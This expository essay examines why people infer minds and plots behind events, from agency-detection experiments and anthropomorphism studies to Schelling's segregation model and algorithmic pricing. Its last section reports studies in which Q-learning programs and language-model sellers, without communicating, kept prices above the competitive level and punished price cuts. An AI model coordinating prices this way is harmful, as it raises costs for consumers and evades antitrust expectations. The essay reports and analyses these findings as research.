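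Nieuwboer and colleagues reported in 2015 that people attribute more intention to threatening natural events, such as a volcanic eruption, than to harmless ones, such as a sunset. People can make that judgment about why something happened without misperceiving anything. Van Elk also found in 2021 that threat increased agency detection. But Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, point out that the threats in both projects, like those used by Maij and colleagues, were separate from the agents people might detect, so the disagreement between those studies leaves open what happens when people fear the agents themselves.

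### Expectation and fog

Andersen explains false alarms through predictive processing, without a special device for detecting agents. In this theory, also called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and uses its errors to improve the next prediction. It relies more on its predictions when the senses seem less reliable, so expectations affect what people see more in the dark than in good light.

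Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, shows how this works. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of an agent after looking = odds of an agent before looking × how many times likelier the sight is if an agent is there than if not

Suppose someone walking in a forest thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next dark shape is a person, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In clear weather, the shape looks like a tree stump. A person is 30 times less likely than a stump to look like that, so the odds fall to 0.05 to 1, or about 5 percent, and the walker sees a stump. In thick fog, a person and a stump look the same, so the probability stays at 60 percent and the walker sees a person. Another walker who started at 10 percent would see a stump in the same fog.

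This example relies on Andersen's assumption that people experience whichever explanation comes out as most probable. Fog therefore produces false alarms about agents only where people expect agents. In Andersen's illustration, an object that someone's shoe bumps into in the dark feels like a snake in a snake pit and like a stone in a quarry.

HADD and predictive processing both predict more false alarms in fog. Andersen sets out several other situations in which they should differ:

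| Situation | HADD | Predictive processing |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy pictures, half of faces and half of houses | More answers of "face" as noise increases | No shift toward faces |
| People look for tumbleweed in fog | No rise in false sightings | More false sightings |
| People return repeatedly to an empty place | False alarms stay about as common | False alarms decline, more slowly in fog |

The first comparison favors Andersen, since van Elk and colleagues found no such shift toward faces. Andersen also asks how HADD could be so hyperactive and still be accurate enough for people to coordinate a hunt for large game.

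Further evidence for the role of expectation comes from the "God helmet", which the neuroscientist Michael Persinger used to apply weak magnetic fields to the brain. He claimed that it could make 80 percent of people sense an invisible presence. Granqvist and colleagues borrowed the equipment and tested it without letting participants or experimenters know whether it was on. Unusual experiences were as common with the helmet off as with it on, and more suggestible people reported more of them. A Danish team that included Andersen later told people that a fake helmet would make them sense a presence, then deprived them of sensory input, and some of them did sense one.

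The most direct test is a 2019 virtual reality experiment by Andersen and three colleagues, which Szymanek and colleagues describe. People explored an environment that contained no agents and reported any they detected. Those whom the researchers had led to expect more agents reported more, and poorer visibility also increased false detections. Only the effect of expectation favors Andersen's account, because both theories predict the effect of visibility. Even the effect of expectation may occur because people who expect many agents report one on weaker evidence, without seeing anything different. Including some real agents would help by letting researchers measure misses as well as false alarms.

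Szymanek and colleagues used a similar method to test the effect of threat. They told everyone to expect the same number of beings in a dark, foggy virtual forest, but told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral. Each person followed a path for five minutes and pressed a button on detecting a being. There were none, so every press was a false alarm. The researchers tested 227 people and excluded 28 who had guessed the purpose of the study, leaving 199 for analysis.

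The group that expected hostile beings was more anxious and pressed the button 4.89 times on average, against 3.08 in the other group. The difference in presses was not statistically significant (p = .060), but a further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. Across the whole sample, more anxious people detected more beings, but believing that something was following them would also make people anxious. The study therefore leaves open whether fear of an agent makes people detect it.

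About 65 percent of the participants pressed the button at least once. The other 35 percent had been asked to look for others and thought the foggy forest was inhabited, but never reported anyone. Those who pressed the button mostly relied on sounds, and only three reports described an actual figure. Some people later realized that they had heard their own virtual footsteps and mistaken them for someone else's.

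Shortly before these results appeared, Szymanek and van Elk (2024) explained in *Testing the enactive model of agency detection* why even a clear effect of threat would not have established HADD. Evolution might have given people a general tendency to expect agents when in danger, which would fit within predictive processing. Or people might treat a racing heart as a sign that something is nearby. Under the threshold formula, there is a simpler possibility. Describing the beings as hostile makes a miss worse, so people might press the button on weaker evidence out of caution, even if they perceived the forest accurately. Szymanek and van Elk suggest experiments in which people do another task, such as gathering food, and detecting agents keeps them safe. That would be closer to the situation in the evolutionary argument, but it would also make one mistake worse than the other again, so researchers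 would need to measure people's beliefs separately.

### Atkinson's defense

Andrew Ross Atkinson published a history and defense of HADD in 2024. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks's summary, Atkinson distinguishes the claim that HADD first gave rise to religion from the claim that it maintains religious belief today. Atkinson argues that critics have rejected the theory because they had the second claim in mind, and that the logic of error management still supports both.

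The distinction does weaken some of the evidence against HADD. Several studies have tested whether religious people are more prone to false alarms. Maij and colleagues found no such link, and neither did Szymanek and colleagues, though few of their participants were religious. These results bear on whether false alarms sustain belief today, but they are weak evidence about how religion began, because most believers now learn about gods from other people.

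Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers understood the claim about origins, and turned to the claim about maintenance to rescue the theory when they found no bias toward false alarms. They add that error management cannot save either claim without evidence of that bias. This second argument is stronger, because both claims assume that people detect too many agents, and error management explains only why such a bias might have evolved. If McKay and Efferson are right, it doesn't explain even that unless something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs. Szymanek and van Elk argue that without evidence that people everywhere naturally develop the capacity, nobody can be confident that it came before religion, and that claims about the distant past may be impossible to disprove in any case.

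A more modest version of HADD is still possible. Szymanek and colleagues suggest that a general bias toward agents could exist within predictive processing, perhaps because people grow up around other people and learn to expect them. But this bias would come from experience, and it would be an error only where there are fewer agents than people are used to. It also would not explain why people in most of the experiments by Maij and colleagues leaned toward answering "absent".

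Willard and Russell-Wilks do not dispute that people, even infants, detect agents easily and quickly. People often see faces in clouds and other objects, but they usually correct the mistake within about a quarter of a second. The evidence gives little support to the claim that human perception is generally biased toward false alarms, though fear may have a small effect, especially in anxious people.

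The one exception in the experiments by Maij and colleagues was the task with moving shapes. People saw intention in 96 percent of the clips designed to show it and in 10 percent of those in which the shapes bounced off each other and the walls. But they also saw it in 55 percent of the clips with random movement. Maij and colleagues call the overall bias small, and the random clips may have contained a cue, since the shapes never touched and could have seemed to be avoiding each other. Still, this task differed from the others in an important way because the shapes were in plain view and people only had to decide whether there was a purpose behind what they saw.

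## Why do people explain events by a mind when they cannot see a cause?

In 1937 the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a granary that had collapsed on some people among the Azande of central Africa. The Azande already knew that termites were responsible when he told them so. They blamed witchcraft because termites did not explain why the granary fell at that moment and on those people. Willard and Russell-Wilks use the case to argue that people often infer a mind when they are looking for an explanation. The Azande could see the collapse and were missing only part of its cause, and nobody had glimpsed a witch or mistaken a shadow for one.

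### Three reasons to think of a mind

*On seeing human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, sets out a prominent three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize.

One factor is what people already know. They know more about human beings, especially themselves, than about anything else, so human thoughts and feelings come to mind first when they reason about something unfamiliar. The theory therefore predicts that people anthropomorphize a thing more when it looks or moves like a person, and less as they learn about the thing itself. It also predicts more anthropomorphism in young children, who understand themselves before they understand animals or machines.

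The other two factors are motives. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. It should make people more likely to see a mind in things that are unpredictable or whose behavior matters to them. Sociality motivation is the wish for company, so lonely people should anthropomorphize more than people who feel close to others.

### Machines that misbehave

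In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested effectance motivation in six studies. In the table, r is a correlation, from −1 to 1, and d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. In the last row, η² is the share of variation the instructions account for.

| Comparison | People | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
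| Computers that fail more or less often | 49 and 63 | More failures went with more of "a mind of its own" and more "beliefs and desires" | r = 0.52 and 0.34 |
| Unpredictable or predictable gadgets | 32 | Mind ratings of 2.02 or 1.69 out of 7 | d = 1.03 |
| Similar gadgets, rated in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 or 1.58 out of 5 | d = 1.36 |
| Robot answering "yes" half the time, mostly "yes", or mostly "no" | 55 | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26 out of 5 | r = 0.34 |
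| Predicting a robot's actions for money, or only watching | 63 | 2.20 or 1.65 out of 7 | d = 0.56 |
| Describing things as human, or objectively | 42 | Greater sense of understanding and predictability | η² = 0.10 |

One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some people read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, without saying which. Asked to answer literally, people credited the unpredictable gadgets with more of a mind. They also found those gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings did not come from liking them.

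The effect was smaller than its d makes it look. The averages differed by a third of a point, and both were near the bottom of the scale. Since individual ratings varied by about a point, the usual formula would give a d of roughly 0.3. The published figure is higher, probably because the calculation accounts for the same people rating both kinds of gadget.

In brain scans, unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that people may mean it literally when they say a gadget has "a mind of its own". But the same region also responds to rewards and to errors in prediction, so the scans can't establish whether people were attributing minds to the gadgets.

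At a museum in Chicago, a robot answered visitors' questions at random. People saw the most mind in it when it said "yes" half the time, but the difference from when it mostly said "yes" was not statistically significant. The result therefore depended heavily on the condition in which the robot kept saying "no".

In the study with payments, everyone watched the same robot, so its behavior cannot explain why those who had to predict it saw more of a mind in it. However, they also rated it slightly higher on ordinary qualities such as efficiency, and the increase in mind ratings was not reliably larger than the increase in these other ratings. Trying to predict the robot may have given people a higher opinion of it in general.

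In the last study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphism satisfies the wish to understand. People watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and described two of them as if they were human and two as a strict behaviorist would. They felt better able to understand and predict the ones they had humanized. The study measured only this feeling, not whether their predictions were more accurate. For Dennett, successful prediction justifies talk of beliefs and desires. People explained things by minds when prediction was difficult, and doing so made them feel more able to predict. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that a system has goals.

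A much larger study supports the link with control. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 people in the United States and found that those who thought gadgets were less controllable anthropomorphized them more. This is a correlation, so it does not replicate the experiments. People might also expect a gadget to be hard to control because they already think it has a mind.

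### The evidence on loneliness

The main purpose of that survey was to repeat an influential set of studies by Epley and three colleagues, *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In the first, lonelier people saw more humanlike qualities in gadgets. In the others, the researchers made people feel lonely, in one case with film clips, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. These people then reported more belief in supernatural agents such as God, or described their pets as more human.

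The first study had only 20 participants, as a reviewer noted in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (2022). With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. A weak link would usually be missed, and if it did reach significance, it would look much stronger than it was. With 885 people, a correlation of about 0.07 is enough, but Xiao and colleagues found weak or no support for a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism.

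Other studies have had mixed results. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism among 178 people in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), and thinking about a close, supportive relationship made people anthropomorphize less. But anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, according to the Association for Psychological Science. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large project to repeat psychology experiments, found insufficient evidence that making people feel disconnected increases belief in supernatural beings. PsyPost's *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* reports that, contrary to the theory, people whom researchers had made to feel socially connected saw robots as more human, while those made to feel disconnected did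 not differ from a control group.

Poor measurement may account for some of this. In a reply published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, the 2024 survey team reported that many people gave the lowest possible answers and that the measures of anthropomorphism were only weakly related to each other. The team had also kept the original gadgets, which were out of date by then. Loneliness may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a lonely person may not want company from a machine. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people anthropomorphized a chatbot more if they had a stronger desire to connect. For now, the evidence is better for effectance motivation than for loneliness.

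### Is intention the first guess?

According to the three-factor theory, anthropomorphism varies with circumstances. *It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) makes a stronger claim about human actions, that adults take every act to be intentional unless they stop and think.

Rosset gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of them intentional. In a second study, people described the actions in their own words and rarely mentioned accidents, even for "She broke the vase". In a third, people who sorted sentences by whether the act was intentional remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who sorted them by pleasantness. Rosset took this to mean that recognizing an accident requires extra thought.

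If this is right, someone who sees a vase break first assumes it was done on purpose, and needs time and attention to conclude that it was an accident. Hurried, distracted or drunk observers should then err toward seeing accidents as deliberate. This default could still be sensible, because most of what people do is intentional. It would mislead people mainly when they applied it to events that nobody caused.

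The effect of time pressure has not held up well. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that hurried people were no more likely to judge ambiguous actions intentional, and that people responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions. Another team found that alcohol increased judgments of intention. But Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) point out in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* that alcohol impairs many abilities at once and that time pressure makes people anxious.

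Eisenkoeck and colleagues therefore interfered only with memory. People watched videos of a finger pressing a key and judged whether its owner had moved it or a device had pulled it down. The device pulled it down in every video. Some people had to remember one or six digits at the same time. About 60 percent of the judgments were "intentional" among the 42 people tested in the laboratory and the 323 tested online, and remembering digits made no reliable difference.

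The memory load was not ideal in either experiment. In the laboratory, people who had to remember six digits got fewer than 15 of 24 memory questions right, when guessing would have given 12, so some may have given up on the digits. Online, people with six digits got more than 21 right, almost as many as people with one digit, which suggests that the task was easy or that some of them wrote the digits down.

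In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025) used several videos of fingers and found that people relied on what they could see, judging a bent finger to be pressing on purpose more often than a straight one. Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people weigh cues and do not automatically assume an intention. The way an action is described also matters. In five studies, Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people judged simple, concrete behaviors intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind, but did not treat more abstract descriptions the same way. A finger press is a very concrete behavior, so the 60 percent figure may not apply to more abstract ones, such as ruining a business.

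A similar dispute concerns explanations of nature. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, found that hurried students accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, which reports two large online studies, attributes the difference to hurried people accepting more false explanations in general, and to the usual rules for excluding participants, which left groups that were no longer comparable. People sometimes lean toward seeing an ambiguous human movement as intentional, but there is little evidence that a hidden belief in purpose emerges whenever they are too busy to suppress it.

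### When a better explanation arrives

Willard and Russell-Wilks reverse Rosset's ordering. They hold that people can see with little effort that something has a goal, but that working out what it believes and feels is demanding enough to distract them from other things. Someone running from a predator doesn't need to work out its beliefs and feelings. People do this when something important remains unexplained and a mind would explain it.

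Willard and Russell-Wilks's main example is weather. A storm has no body or face to mistake for a person's, yet people around the world have blamed storms on an angry god. Anger explains why a particular storm is unusually bad and suggests a remedy, because people know ways to calm an angry person. Storms end anyway, so without careful records it is difficult to show that the remedy doesn't work. Willard and Russell-Wilks also cite the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who observed more ritual before deep-sea fishing, where success was uncertain, than before other kinds of fishing.

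The theory differs from the perceptual account in what it predicts when people learn of a good mechanical cause. If the impression of a mind comes from cues, it should remain after people learn the cause. Braitenberg's cart will presumably still look aggressive to someone who has seen its wiring, because it moves the same way. If people infer a mind because they lack another explanation, they should stop once they have one. Willard and Russell-Wilks point to China, where rainmaking rituals declined although nobody had shown that they failed. People had learned a different explanation of rain, and the rituals no longer seemed plausible. Germs have likewise largely replaced spirits as the explanation of disease.

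This history fits their theory well but does not rule out HADD. Barrett, who named HADD, accepts that people usually dismiss a false detection, so a defender of HADD could say that science helps them do so. Much else also changed along with ideas about rain. The stronger argument against HADD is that the weather offers few perceptual cues of an agent, so a theory based on cues has trouble explaining why anyone thought the weather had a mind.

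A weakness of the new theory is that people who cannot see a cause for an event do not have to explain it by a mind. Willard and Russell-Wilks acknowledge that many people explain good and bad fortune by karma, an impersonal force. They answer that people draw on what is familiar, and little is more familiar than other people, but this does not let us predict when people will invoke karma rather than a god.

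An experiment could also separate the wish for an explanation from the wish to predict. Suppose half of the people who read about the erratic Clocky also learned that a chip chooses its response at random. They would know why it behaves as it does but still be unable to predict it. If people see a mind in Clocky because they lack an explanation, this group should see less of one. If unpredictability is enough, learning about the chip should make no difference.

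### Many causes, none in view

People often cannot see what caused an event in a coupled system. Huygens's two clocks had a single hidden connection, but ten parts that all affect one another have 45 connections between pairs, and 100 parts have 4,950. Even an observer who knew the rule for every pair could rarely trace one event back through them all. Such systems can also change abruptly, which often makes them unpredictable.

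People who know how something works may therefore still explain an event by a mind, because a mechanical explanation competes with a mental one only if it answers the question they are asking. The Azande knew that termites weaken granaries, but this did not tell them why the granary fell when it did. Similarly, knowing that clocks affect each other through a beam does not explain why they locked today and not yesterday. The equation does explain this, if someone has measured the coupling and found that it has just passed the threshold.

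The same habit can also make people miss agents that are there. People who infer a mind when they cannot see a cause will tend to overlook an agent whose parts they understand well, such as an ant colony, because nothing seems left to explain.

People find it harder to leave an event unexplained when it causes harm. In experiments that Waytz and colleagues cite, Carey Morewedge found that people were more likely to blame an intentional agent when an event was bad or unexpected.

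## When does a harmful pattern in society have someone behind it?

People readily blame wars, unemployment and shortages on someone. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper called this habit the "conspiracy theory of society". The theory holds that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted and planned it. Popper thought it was a remnant of religion. Homer's gods had plotted the Trojan War, and people who no longer believed in those gods blamed monopolists or imperialists instead.

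Popper accepted that people conspire, but he argued that plots seldom turn out as the plotters hoped, and that social science should mainly trace the unintended effects of deliberate actions. For example, a house buyer does not want prices to rise, but each extra buyer tends to push them up. Someone who assumed that every price rise is planned would look for estate agents colluding.

Popper's argument is a good one against the claim that all social events have planners, but few people believe that claim, and we can learn little from the argument about any particular event. Even a failed plot can explain what happened, though the plotters wanted something else. Critics have also complained that the argument protects real conspirators by making any suspicion of a plot look naive.

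### Invisible and hidden hands

Robert Nozick described two kinds of surprising explanation, and returned to them in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994). An invisible-hand explanation shows that a pattern that looks as if someone must have designed it came from people who had no such pattern in mind. It corrects the mistake of seeing a designer where there is none. A hidden-hand explanation corrects the opposite mistake by showing that someone intended events that look accidental or unrelated.

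Nozick identifies two processes behind invisible-hand patterns. In one, a filter removes everything that doesn't fit. If shops in bad locations close, the remaining shops will look well placed even if their owners chose the locations at random. In the other, each part adjusts to its neighbors, which changes the conditions its neighbors adjust to. Huygens's clocks synchronized this way.

A pattern can also arise by accident and later be maintained on purpose. In Nozick's sketch of how a ruling class might arise, wealthy parents send their children to schools where they will meet other wealthy children. The children marry each other, hire people they know and eventually approach the government together about shared concerns. None of them set out to create a ruling class, but once it exists, its members may deliberately maintain it. Someone can also design an institution whose incentives lead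 people to produce a pattern they don't notice, so a pattern can have a designer even if none of the participants intended it.

### A street that sorts itself

One of Nozick's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, from around 1970. The model has two kinds of household. Each household wants at least a certain share of its neighbors to be of its own kind, and moves if the share is too low.

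A small version has 12 houses around a lake, with house 12 next to house 1. Six households are of kind A and six are of kind B. Each household has four neighbors, two on each side, and is content if at least two of them are of its own kind. Two discontented households of different kinds will trade houses if that would make both content.

If A and B alternate all the way around, everyone has exactly two neighbors of their own kind and nobody wants to move. Now suppose the households in houses 4 and 5 swap for an unrelated reason, such as a better view.

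| Event | Houses 1 to 12 | Discontented houses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | none |
| 4 and 5 swap by chance | A B A A B B A B A B A B | 2, 4, 5, 7 |
| 2 and 4 trade | A A A B B B A B A B A B | 7, 12 |
| 7 and 12 trade | A A A B B B B B A B A A | 9, 10 |
| 9 and 10 trade | A A A B B B B B B A A A | none |

Each trade satisfies the two households that make it but can upset others. When the households in houses 2 and 4 trade places, the household in house 12 loses a neighbor of its own kind and becomes discontented, although it hasn't moved. After three trades, all the As live on one side of the lake and all the Bs on the other. On average, 75 percent of a household's neighbors are now of its own kind, though every household would have been content with half.

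The chance swap does not always lead to this. Any of four trades could come first after the swap. One reverses it and restores the mixed street, and the other three all end in complete separation.

The separated street is an equilibrium, like the angle to which the clocks return after a push. If the households in houses 3 and 4 swap across the boundary, they become the only discontented ones, and the only trade open to them puts them back. Someone who watched the households separate and then return to their places after the swap might well suspect, wrongly, that somebody was enforcing the separation.

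The model shows that segregation can occur without a plan and without anyone wanting to live apart, but not that any real city became segregated this way. Schelling acknowledged that organized action and differences in income also separate people. In American cities, property covenants barred Black buyers and federal mortgage rules favored white neighborhoods. A map of a segregated city may look the same whether or not anyone planned the segregation, so an investigator also has to know how it came about.

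### Who believes in plots?

Some people may be quicker than others to suspect a planner. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, tested whether people who see ambiguous acts as deliberate also believe more in conspiracies. They gave students 12 of Rosset's sentences, such as "She kicked the dog", and asked them to describe what they imagined and then say whether it happened on purpose. The students also rated general claims about conspiracies, for example that someone is suppressing technology that would harm industry.

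*Someone is Pulling the Strings* (Douglas, Sutton and colleagues, 2016) asked people about well-known conspiracy theories, showed them Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes, and had them rate how conscious and purposeful the shapes seemed. Both projects also used a questionnaire on anthropomorphism, with questions such as how far the average mountain has free will.

| Study | People | Measure | Correlation with conspiracy belief |
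|---|---|---|---|
| Brotherton and French, Study 1 | 83 | Anthropomorphism | 0.39 |
| Brotherton and French, Study 2 | 86 | Ambiguous acts seen as deliberate | 0.22 |
| Douglas and colleagues, Study 1 | 202 | Anthropomorphism | 0.35 |
| | | Purpose seen in moving shapes | 0.17 |
| Douglas and colleagues, Study 2 | 330 | Anthropomorphism | 0.41 |
| | | Purpose seen in moving shapes | 0.22 |

The links with judgments of particular acts or movements are weak. A correlation of 0.22 means that one measure accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. When Douglas and colleagues took paranormal beliefs and other factors into account in their second study, the link with the moving shapes narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). It is also unclear whether seeing purpose in this film is an error.

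The link with anthropomorphism is stronger, but it may have little to do with detecting intentions. In a third study, Brotherton and French gave 86 people both the questionnaire and the ambiguous sentences. People who anthropomorphized more were no more likely to see the acts as deliberate (r = −0.10), though each measure separately predicted conspiracy belief. The questionnaire measures considered opinions, such as whether a mountain might have free will, rather than snap judgments. Brotherton and French suggest that it may pick up a general openness to unusual ideas.

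All of these results are correlations, so the influence could run the other way. A person who already thinks that powerful groups plan most events might also assume that someone who kicked a dog meant to do it. In two studies of 1,253 people, Hart and Graether (2018) found that believing the world is dangerous and finding depth in meaningless statements also each independently predicted conspiracy belief. These findings don't help decide whether a particular plot exists, and Douglas and colleagues note that some conspiracy theories are true.

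### Markets that climb

People also describe social patterns as agents without believing in a plot. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) compares saying that a stock index "climbed" with saying that it "was pushed higher". The study used indices rather than single companies because "Apple picked up its pace" could refer to what Apple's employees did, whereas nobody coordinates all the companies in the Nasdaq.

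In one experiment, students saw a day's prices with a commentator's description, then forecast the next day's close on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no change. Daily market movements are close to random, so one day's direction is little help in predicting the next day's. The researchers subtracted the forecasts made after falling days from those made after rising days. A larger difference means a stronger expectation that the trend will continue.

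| Description | Difference with prices in a chart | Difference with prices in a table |
|---|---|---|
| As the action of an agent | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| As the movement of an object | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors made students expect the trend to continue, mainly when they saw a chart. The paper reports 64 students, though its statistical tests imply more than 100.

Morris and colleagues think the metaphor led students to see the price's path as the movement of something with a goal. But the students may have just taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator was confident. The wording affected what they thought the commentator expected much more than it affected their own forecasts, and the effect on their forecasts disappeared once the analysis controlled for what they thought the commentator expected. Morris and colleagues answer that a hint from the commentator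 should work as well with a table as with a chart. For the students' own forecasts, however, the difference between chart and table was not statistically significant, so the simpler explanation remains possible.

The researchers also collected 1,454 descriptions of indices from a CNBC business program in the first half of 2000. About 39 percent used agent metaphors, and these were more common on days when the index rose (r = 0.27). On days when it fell, commentators more often described the market as a falling object. Morewedge's finding that people blame agents for bad events might lead one to expect the opposite. Agent metaphors may depend more on the direction of the line on the chart than on who gets hurt, and they are poor evidence that commentators suspect anyone of moving prices.

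### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

The British management theorist Stafford Beer coined the phrase "the purpose of a system is what it does." People often use it to argue that a harmful result is no accident. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the phrase in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, published on Astral Codex Ten in April 2025. He argued that if it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of Ukraine's army would be to fight Russia to a stalemate, and the purpose of the New York buses would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital and the army are trying to do something difficult and only partly succeeding, while the carbon dioxide is a side effect of a service that works.

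Many readers replied that Alexander had misunderstood the phrase, and he answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, whose title uses the phrase's initials. One reply was that people who know about a side effect and carry on have made it part of the purpose. Alexander objected that this erases a useful distinction. He imagined a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide, with pipes that people sometimes ride motorcycles along. The department might produce the same mixture of transport and pollution as the buses, but it would respond very differently to a cleaner engine.

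Another reply was that there is no point in attributing a purpose to a system that constantly fails at it. Alexander's counterexample was Iranian intelligence, which had repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear program. Someone who knows that it is trying to keep them out can predict that it will question security staff and intercept messages, which they couldn't predict from its results alone. This argument is close to Dennett's case for the intentional stance.

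Some readers pointed out that Beer's field, cybernetics, also studies systems that nobody designed. One cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who held that people should deduce a system's purpose from its behavior, not its stated goals. Alexander accepted this way of talking for undesigned systems with no people in them, but thought it worked badly for social systems because what looks like one system may be several groups in conflict. In San Francisco, he wrote, some groups try to build shelters for homeless people and others try to stop the police from forcing people into them. Each group does what it says it does, and together they prolong homelessness. As on Schelling's street, the combined result need not be anyone's goal.

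The most popular defense was the more modest claim that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it may be succeeding at something else. Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but objected that the phrase makes it sound like the only possibility.

A tolerated failure is stronger evidence of a hidden purpose when it would be easy to fix. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency has a hidden purpose, or odds of 1 to 9. The agency then fails for ten years although a cheap remedy is well known. If an honest agency would have a 20 percent chance of failing for that long, and one that benefited from failure would have a 90 percent chance, the failure is 4.5 times as likely under the hidden purpose. The odds rise to 1 to 2, or about 33 percent. A cancer hospital's failures barely change the odds, because even a hospital that wanted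 to cure everyone would still lose many patients.

### Side effect, selection or design

A reader named Leah Libresco Sargeant proposed asking whether a system would happily switch to doing the good without the bad if it could, as a cancer hospital would. Alexander found the test interesting but asked who would make the switch. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board and donors might agree to the change while the chief executive refused.

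This objection makes the test more useful if an investigator applies it to each group separately. The test can then help distinguish three explanations for a harm. The harm is a side effect if nobody acts to produce or preserve it. It persists through selection by beneficiaries if nobody planned it but those who gain from it maintain it, for example by blocking repairs. It is by design if someone set things up to produce it.

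| Evidence | Side effect | Selection by beneficiaries | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offers a cheap fix that keeps the benefits | Most people involved accept it | Those who gain from the harm resist it | Those who planned the harm resist it |
| Records from before the harm began | Nobody treats it as an aim | Nobody treats it as an aim | Someone discusses how to bring it about |
| A new rule closes the route by which the harm arises | The harm stops | Those who gain try to reopen the route | Planners look for another route |

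No single row is enough to show whether someone is behind a pattern. People may resist a fix because they doubt it will work, and missing records mean little if the planners had reason to destroy them. The third row, which uses William James's contrast between the lover and the iron filings, can provide evidence that a harm is not just a side effect. But people who benefit from a harm they did not create can also learn to pursue it, as Nozick's ruling class does. Early records are therefore the best evidence of how a pattern began, and recent reactions to proposed changes show who maintains it now.

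### When software sets the price

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters accused landlords of using it to fix prices, according to Law360's *Renters Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. A settlement doesn't establish that anyone agreed on prices, and experiments suggest that software can keep prices high without such an agreement.

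In the best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually learns which bring the most profit over time. The programs learned to charge more than they would have under competition, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it by charging low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

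Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Some argue that the programs haven't tried enough alternatives to discover that undercutting is profitable, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The punishment of price cuts is evidence against this explanation, because a program that had merely stopped searching would have no particular reason to respond to a rival's cut and then return to a higher price.

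Lee ran a similar market with four sellers, each operated by a language model. Lee told the models that each unit cost 1.00 to supply and asked them to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning coordination. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. At the higher price, each seller earned 0.20 per round instead of 0.08. But sellers had a strong incentive to undercut, because one that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and reduce each of the others' profits to 0.08.

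Lee measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit at the joint maximum. Four copies of Claude reached 79 percent of the possible gain, four of Gemini 72 percent and four of DeepSeek 24 percent. Copies of GPT gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Lee used the cheapest version of each model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

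When different models shared a market, Gemini opened with the highest price and kept prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and earned more. An investigator who looked only at who benefited would have suspected DeepSeek first, even though Gemini had raised prices.

How a seller uses a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues had sellers offer identical products, so the cheapest seller took all the customers. Language models that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high when they competed with copies of themselves. Models that saw a summary and revised their strategy every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. So did most older learning methods, though one called UCB kept prices near the maximum when it competed against itself.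 Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and conclude that regulators need to examine both a model's instructions and how sellers deploy it.

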